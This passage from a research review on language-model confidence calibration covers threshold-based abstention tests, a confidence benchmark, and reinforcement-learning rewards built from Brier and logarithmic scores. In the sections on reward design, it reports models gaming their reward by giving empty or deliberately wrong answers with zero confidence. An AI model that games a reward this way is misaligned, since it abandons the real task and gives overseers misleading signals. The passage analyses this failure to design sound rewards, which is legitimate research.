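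A program can also decide which answers to accept, by taking those with the highest stated confidence. At the same coverage, the full prompt's targeting was 28.7% better than this method's on average. Most of that gain comes from Llama, the oldest and weakest of the three models, for which the full prompt was 78% better. It was 16% better for Gemini and 8% worse for GPT-5 mini.

### The size of the payoff

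With the payoffs in the full prompt, answering is worthwhile when p − (1 − p) exceeds 0.4, or p exceeds 0.7. GPT-5 mini was right on 64.5% of the questions it answered, so it scored about 0.34 points per question, less than the 0.40 from always abstaining. With plain permission to say "I don't know", it answered fewer questions with 78% accuracy, which would have scored about 0.45 under the same payoffs. Zong and colleagues criticize the plain-permission prompt for excessive abstention, and its targeting was worse, at 0.345, but a user who faced these payoffs would have been better off with it.

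The researchers also tried extreme payoffs. The first row of the table matches the earlier results for the prompt without the principles, so the other rows probably used that prompt too. The shares of questions answered are calculated from the other reported rates.

| Right / wrong / abstain | Answer if p exceeds | Questions answered | Wrong among answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| +1 / −1 / +0.4 | 0.70 | 69% | 42% |
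| +100 / −1 / +0.4 | 0.01 | 75% | 45% |
| +1 / −100 / +0.4 | 0.99 | 69% | 43% |
| +1 / −1 / +40 | never | 43% | 29% |

Making the penalty for a wrong answer a hundred times larger had almost no effect, although the model should then have answered only when nearly certain. A reward of 40 points for abstaining had a clear effect, but the model still answered 43% of the questions when it should have answered none. Mentioning payoffs improved the model's choices, but the model didn't calculate which choices would score best.

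### Abstaining more without following the threshold

*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) directly tested whether models respond to the confidence threshold they are given. A model that compares a fixed confidence with the threshold can't decline a question when the threshold is 0.5 and then answer it when the threshold is 0.9, and the share of questions it answers can't rise as the threshold rises. Models can fail these tests no matter how often they abstain.

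Moon tested four small open models, OLMo 3, OLMo 2, Tulu 3 and SmolLM3, at three stages of training each, for a total of 12 versions with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Moon also tested eight other open models with up to 32 billion parameters. The 1,000 questions came from TriviaQA and PopQA.

The main prompt used the rule from the *Nature* paper, which instructs the model to abstain below the threshold and specifies the credit for abstaining. A second prompt added the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'." Moon compared the two on 500 of the questions. The table gives the abstention rates.

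| Models | Threshold | Rule only | Rule and added line |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average of the 12 versions | none stated | 4% | 54% |
| Average of the 12 versions | 0.5 | 24% | 93% |
| Average of the 12 versions | 0.75 | 20% | 91% |
| Average of the 12 versions | 0.9 | 19% | 92% |
| Phi-4, 14 billion parameters | 0.5 | 17% | 38% |
| Phi-4, 14 billion parameters | 0.9 | 14% | 41% |

The added line raised abstention by about 70 points at each threshold. With the line, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by 0.8 points. Without it, the same increase lowered abstention by 5.5 points, the opposite of what the rule requires. Models answered an average of 13.5% of the questions at one threshold after declining them at a lower one, and the final version of OLMo 3 did so on 40%.

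The prompt's wording affected abstention more than the number it stated. At t = 0.75, the model abstained 24% of the time when the prompt stated a penalty of 3 points instead of a reward of 0.75, close to the 20% in the table. It abstained 35% and 10% of the time with two paraphrases of the rule, and 55% with a sentence that set no threshold but allowed it to say "I don't know".

These percentages depend on what counts as abstaining. Replies from OLMo 2, Tulu 3 and SmolLM3 almost never stated an abstention in the first sentence, so a simple text search found hardly any. Moon used a language model to grade the replies, and its grades matched hand-checked labels on 97% of a random sample of 240.

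### Where the threshold gets lost

Moon explains the results by separating three things a model needs to follow the rule: a way to abstain, a usable estimate of how likely its answer is to be right, and the ability to compare that estimate with the threshold. The added line provides only a way to abstain, but it can raise the abstention rate by itself.

After each answer, Moon asked the model for the probability, from 0 to 100, that it was correct. In eight of the 12 versions, this stated confidence was 90 or higher on at least 93% of the questions, though the models were right on only 35% to 61% of them. A model that acted on these numbers would answer nearly every question. But the models' decisions were only loosely related to their stated confidence. They answered just 6 percentage points more often when it was above the threshold than when it was below.

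Moon also asked each model, in a new conversation, whether its answer was correct, and recorded the probability it assigned to "True". These probabilities had AUROCs between 0.66 and 0.83, so the models had some information about which of their answers were wrong. It isn't clear how much of that information they failed to use in their decisions, because the estimate changed with the grader and with how Moon treated answers that differed between prompts.

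Moon tested the comparison with the threshold separately by supplying the probability. Each prompt contained a question, the model's own earlier answer and a stated probability that the answer was correct. If that probability was 70%, for example, the model should give the answer when t is 0.5 and abstain when t is 0.9. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly, the 12 versions averaged 0.037. A model that changed its decision gradually around the right thresholds could still score about 0.2.

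The average was 0.18 when the prompt gave only the numbers and no question. Qwen3-14B, one of the larger models, scored 0.46 with real questions. But even with the added line, it abstained on its own answers only 3.4 points more often at the highest threshold than at the lowest. So a model that can partly apply the rule to a given probability may not apply it to its own confidence.

A model with a flat 91% to 93% could still be following its instructions. With the added line and a threshold of 0.5, OLMo 3 declined 483 of 500 questions, and when forced to answer those, it was right only 32% of the time. A model that assigned each of those answers a 32% chance of being right would be correct to decline them all at every threshold, though it would have failed to distinguish the right answers from the wrong ones.

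Larger commercial models seem to respond more to the number. The four in Kalai and colleagues' experiment abstained more as the threshold rose, and so did GPT-4o in the four-phase test from the previous section. But the four models still had negative net scores, which Moon quotes as −0.05 to −0.31 with a penalty of 3 and −1.01 to −1.50 with a penalty of 9.

Moon's results may seem to contradict those of Zong and colleagues, because the threshold in Moon's main prompt is itself a reward for abstaining, and raising it changed little. Moon suggests that models respond more to whether abstaining earns a reward than to the size of that reward.

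### Applying the threshold outside the model

A program can enforce the threshold instead. Moon recalibrated the "True" probabilities with isotonic regression, then accepted a model's forced answer only when the result exceeded t. The table compares this method with adding the line to the prompt, averaged over the 12 versions. The last two columns give the points per question above t, the score for abstaining.

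| Threshold | Answered, prompt | Answered, program | Accuracy, prompt | Accuracy, program | Gain, prompt | Gain, program |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 7% | 46% | 82% | 71% | 0.025 | 0.092 |
| 0.75 | 9% | 17% | 84% | 82% | 0.008 | 0.012 |
| 0.9 | 8% | 4% | 81% | 89% | −0.005 | 0.001 |

By design, the program answers fewer questions as the threshold rises. At 0.5 it clearly earns more, because it accepts many answers that are more likely right than wrong but that the models would have declined. At 0.75 the difference is too small to be sure of.

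The recalibration used correct answers from the same set of questions, and users often won't have those. When Moon calibrated the program on TriviaQA and applied it to PopQA with a threshold of 0.75, it answered 29% of the questions and scored lower than it would have by always abstaining. Calibrating on PopQA and applying the program to TriviaQA made it cautious, but it still beat the prompt at a threshold of 0.5. A program can therefore enforce a threshold perfectly and lose points because its probabilities are wrong for the questions at hand.

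Moon also trained OLMo 3 to decide for itself whether to answer, using examples with thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9. The trained model answered 31% of the questions at 0.5 but only 17% at the more lenient threshold of 0.3, which it hadn't seen in training. A version trained on four thresholds did better, answering 64% at 0.3, 27% at 0.5 and 5% at 0.75. But when Moon added the sentence "Keep your reply to a few words" before the question, this version answered 93% of the questions at 0.75.

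## Training a model to report its confidence

Most of the small models that Moon tested stated a confidence of 90 or more on nearly every question, which left little to compare with a threshold. Larger models do better, though unevenly. To measure how well they state their confidence, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Bench*, gave fifteen models 200 multiple-choice questions, three times each. The benchmark, called ConfidenceBench, has 50 questions of each of four kinds:

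- spatial puzzles, such as where a marble ends up when someone turns over a mug with a hole in it
- exact calculations
- recall of a particular word in a well-known book
- "unknowable" facts, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day

The models gave a probability from 0 to 100% that each answer was right. The researchers keep the questions private so that developers can't train on them, but this also prevents anyone else from checking them.

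The benchmark uses the Brier score. Someone who picks one of the four options at random and always reports 25% scores 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875 on average, and the researchers use this as their baseline. They score a refusal as a random answer with 25% confidence, because leaving refusals out would favour a model that refuses the hard questions. Most refusals were on the book questions and cited copyright.

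The last column of the table is the score that each participant would have got by reporting its own overall accuracy every time.

| Participant | Brier score | Accuracy | Score with constant confidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.103 | 76.0% | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.103 | 82.7% | 0.143 |
| Human volunteer | 0.105 | 70.5% | 0.208 |
| GPT-5, standard reasoning | 0.117 | 76.6% | 0.179 |
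| GPT-5, high reasoning | 0.121 | 75.8% | 0.183 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0.131 | 72.1% | 0.201 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 0.133 | 70.5% | 0.208 |
| GPT-5, low reasoning | 0.141 | 74.9% | 0.188 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.145 | 69.0% | 0.214 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.149 | 74.5% | 0.190 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.183 | 70.8% | 0.207 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.191 | 67.3% | 0.220 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.213 | 69.4% | 0.212 |
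| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.227 | 60.6% | 0.239 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.251 | 57.8% | 0.244 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.367 | 55.3% | 0.247 |

Five models score worse than the random guesser, but the comparison is a little unfair to them. A guesser who is usually wrong, and knows it, has less uncertainty to lose points on than a model that is right 60% of the time. Compared with a constant confidence instead, only three models do worse, and Gemini 2.5 Pro misses by a hair. The two leaders also look less alike. Claude Opus 4.6 improves on its constant by 0.079, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which makes fewer mistakes, by 0.040. The volunteer, who had internet access and one minute per question, improves by 0.103. (That is one person, and newer models have since replaced the leaders.)

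### Three ways to ask

Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, compared stated confidence with two other signals that require no training, using DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5. For one, they showed each model its answer and asked for the probability that it was true. For the other, they asked the question three more times and counted how many replies matched the original answer.

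| Model | Signal | Brier score | AUROC | AURC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek Flash | Stated with the answer | 0.042 | 0.96 | 0.009 |
| DeepSeek Flash | Self-evaluation afterwards | 0.132 | 0.92 | 0.012 |
| DeepSeek Flash | Repeated answers | 0.057 | 0.77 | 0.046 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Stated with the answer | 0.049 | 0.94 | 0.009 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Self-evaluation afterwards | 0.061 | 0.96 | 0.007 |
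| Claude Sonnet 5 | Repeated answers | 0.148 | 0.79 | 0.033 |

These figures come from only 99 TriviaQA questions, after the researchers removed one with a disputed answer. DeepSeek made nine mistakes and Sonnet eight, so a single mistake can move the AUROC by more than 0.1, and the difference between the first two signals could easily be due to chance. The weakness of repeated answers is more believable, because in four of DeepSeek's nine mistakes and two of Sonnet's eight, all three extra replies repeated the error. Ghosh and colleagues found that agreement was the more informative signal, but they used ten samples and much weaker models.

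DeepSeek's self-evaluation has a poor Brier score for a different reason. It was too low on average, at 0.78 when 91% of the answers were right, and recalibration could fix that. Rephrasing the request for a self-evaluation also moved between 4% and 9% of the scores across a threshold of 0.8, although the answers hadn't changed.

### A reward that includes confidence

Developers train reasoning models largely by *reinforcement learning*, in which the model attempts many questions and training strengthens whatever led to a high reward. The usual reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If a model has probability p of being right, its average reward is p whether it reports 60% or 99% confidence, so training with this reward does nothing to correct overconfidence.

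Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtract a Brier penalty. If q is the stated confidence, the reward is

[right] − (q − [right])²

where [right] is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Using the expansion of the Brier score from the first section, the average reward is

p − p(1 − p) − (q − p)² = p² − (q − p)²

Suppose a model has a 60% chance of being right. If it reports 0.6, its reward is 0.84 when right and −0.36 when wrong, for an average of 0.36. If it reports 0.9, its reward is 0.99 when right and −0.81 when wrong, for an average of 0.27. Reporting the true chance instead of 0.9 therefore raises the average reward by 0.09, or a third.

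If the model accurately reports the probability p that its answer is right, its expected reward is p², which grows with p. The model therefore does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and reporting that probability. The Brier score alone wouldn't ensure this, because a model can get a perfect score by giving an answer that is sure to be wrong and reporting a confidence of 0. Under the combined reward, this earns 0, which is never more than p².

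Adding a correctness reward doesn't work with every proper scoring rule, however. Suppose a slightly better answer turns a few wrong answers into right ones, while the reported confidence stays at p. Each conversion gains the reward for correctness but replaces the penalty for a wrong answer at that confidence with the penalty for a right one. If confidence is low, the penalty for being right is the larger of the two. The model therefore always gains from a better answer only if

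penalty when right − penalty when wrong ≤ reward for correctness

at every level of confidence. With the Brier score, the left side is (1 − p)² − p² = 1 − 2p, which never exceeds 1. With the logarithmic score it is ln((1 − p)/p), which grows without limit as p approaches 0, so no finite reward for correctness is enough. An honest model with a 60% chance of being right would average 0.6 − 0.67 = −0.07 under that score, and would earn more by giving a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0.

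Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, connect such rewards with the exam rule in the previous section, which sets a confidence target t and a penalty of t/(1 − t) for mistakes. They prove that averaging the exam score over many targets gives a reward that never favours a worse answer. If the targets have a density of 2(1 − t), which makes low targets more common than high ones, the average is exactly the reward that Damani and colleagues use.

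### What happens when the condition fails

Both groups tried rewards that break the condition. When Damani and colleagues rewarded a trained model for its Brier score alone, it started giving empty or trivial answers with a confidence of 0. Its calibration was perfect because its accuracy was also 0%.

Tan and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model using several rewards. The table shows its accuracy on questions from which they had removed some of the source text.

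| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness and Brier score | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness and twice the Brier score | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness and logarithmic score | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
| Brier score only | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Doubling the Brier penalty makes the average reward for an honest report p(2p − 1), which is negative whenever p is below one half. The model should then give up on questions it is more likely to get wrong than right, and the losses were indeed proportionally largest on the hard ones. Since the Brier score is bounded, this shows that a bounded penalty isn't enough unless the reward for correctness is also large enough.

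The condition describes the reward a model could earn, but training doesn't always lead the model to that reward. Doubling the penalty barely affected accuracy on one set of mathematics problems but reduced it to almost zero on a harder set. In Damani and colleagues' main experiment, the logarithmic version lost only a few points of accuracy. A reward that meets the condition can still reduce accuracy. One of the rewards that Tan and colleagues prove safe cut accuracy on the easier problems of the harder set from 53% to 33%.

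### Results on familiar and new questions

For their main experiment, Damani and colleagues trained a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of the paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so the model often lacked the facts it needed. They then tested it on HotpotQA and on six other datasets covering trivia, science, mathematics and common sense. The third row of the table is for a setup with a second language model, trained to predict whether the first one's answers are right.

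| Training | HotpotQA: accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Other datasets: accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Correctness only, with second model | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| Correctness and Brier score | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

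Adding the Brier term barely reduced accuracy. On HotpotQA it lowered the Brier score from 0.37 to 0.21. But a model that is right 63% of the time and always reports 63% confidence would score 0.23, so most of that improvement came from lowering the average confidence. Discrimination also improved, with AUROC rising from 0.50 to 0.69. But the probability that the correctness-trained model assigned to the words of its answer already had an AUROC of 0.72 on HotpotQA, and a developer with labelled data could have recalibrated that probability instead.

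The evidence for the training is stronger on the other datasets, where the trained confidence had an AUROC of 0.68, compared with 0.60 for the answer's probability. Its calibration transferred less well, with an ECE of 0.21 on those datasets and 0.03 on HotpotQA.

The trained model also writes an analysis of its doubts before it gives a number. The analysis improves calibration a little, but the reward improves it much more. Asking the correctness-trained model for the same analysis lowered its ECE on HotpotQA from 0.37 to 0.34, while the model trained with the Brier term had an ECE of 0.09 without any analysis.

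Training on mathematics gave weaker results on new subjects, with an AUROC of 0.60 and an ECE of 0.25. A variant that first studied 500 written examples of such analyses reached an AUROC of 0.66, but its accuracy on those subjects fell to 43.8%, from 50.9% without the examples. This variant often worked out the right answer and then put an unrelated number in the answer field. Adding a line to the prompt telling it not to do this brought accuracy back to 49.8%.

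### Training only the confidence

A developer can also prevent deliberate mistakes by fixing the answer first and rewarding only the confidence. Damani and colleagues tried this with a Brier reward, starting from their correctness-trained model. The model's ECE on HotpotQA fell to 0.08, but its AUROC was only 0.53, so it closely resembled System A.

Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025), in *Rewarding Doubt*, got a better result with the logarithmic score, which is safe to use when the answer can't change. They describe the report as a bet in which higher confidence is a larger stake. For example, raising a report from 0.6 to 0.9 gains ln(0.9/0.6) = 0.41 if the answer is right and loses ln(0.4/0.1) = 1.39 if it is wrong, so raising it improves the expected score only when the chance of being right is above 77%. The same score trained the confidence head of Phua's gridworld agents,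 but *Rewarding Doubt* has the model write its confidence as a number from 0 to 10.

*ConfTuner* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to report its confidence without reinforcement learning. Just before the model writes its confidence, it has a probability for each number it might write. The loss is the average of the Brier penalties that the numbers from 0 to 100 would incur, weighted by the model's probabilities. This average is lowest when the model puts all its probability on the number closest to its true chance of being right. Training used 2,000 questions, with one answer to each, and took four minutes on four graphics processors.

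The table compares stated confidence before and after training. The rows for "four other datasets" are averages.

| Training and base model | Questions | ECE | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bani-Harouni and colleagues, Llama 3 8B | TriviaQA (used in training) | 0.35 → 0.02 | 0.59 → 0.86 |
| | CommonsenseQA | 0.28 → 0.29 | 0.54 → 0.64 |
| | MedQA (medical exams) | 0.45 → 0.11 | 0.51 → 0.66 |
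| Li and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B | HotpotQA (used in training) | 0.48 → 0.04 | 0.69 → 0.74 |
| | Four other datasets | 0.23 → 0.13 | 0.57 → 0.66 |
| Li and colleagues, Qwen2.5 7B | HotpotQA (used in training) | 0.63 → 0.42 | 0.69 → 0.72 |
| | Four other datasets | 0.31 → 0.25 | 0.60 → 0.68 |
| Li and colleagues, Ministral 8B | HotpotQA (used in training) | 0.68 → 0.10 | 0.52 → 0.79 |
| | Four other datasets | 0.38 → 0.21 | 0.52 → 0.65 |

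Discrimination improved in every row, so neither method merely lowers the average confidence. For Llama 3.1 on HotpotQA, though, lower average confidence was most of the change, since the ECE fell almost to zero and the AUROC rose by only 0.05. On new questions, the AUROC is between 0.64 and 0.68 for every method and base model, and the HotpotQA-trained model of Damani and colleagues is at the top of that range. These models discriminate about as well as System C, whose most confident answer was wrong. The gains in calibration are less dependable, and there was none on CommonsenseQA, probably because a level of confidence that suits one set of questions needn't suit another.

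The AUROC of 0.86 on TriviaQA may be somewhat inflated. Bani-Harouni and colleagues counted an answer as right if its words overlapped enough with the reference answer, and this rule tends to reject long answers. Low confidence in long answers may therefore have raised the AUROC, as it probably did for Mistral in Cacioli's study. The multiple-choice datasets are less prone to this inflation, and the AUROC was much lower on them.

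A higher AUROC also doesn't mean a model has learned to monitor itself. Li and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 to rate the answers of GPT-4o, a larger model whose internal activity it can't read. Averaged over the five datasets, Llama's ratings had an AUROC of 0.63 and an ECE of 0.10, compared with 0.59 and 0.16 for GPT-4o's own stated confidence. Most of the AUROC advantage came from one dataset, and the two were nearly equal on the other four. Llama could use only the question and the answer, and a model trained to rate its own answers may rely on the same clues.
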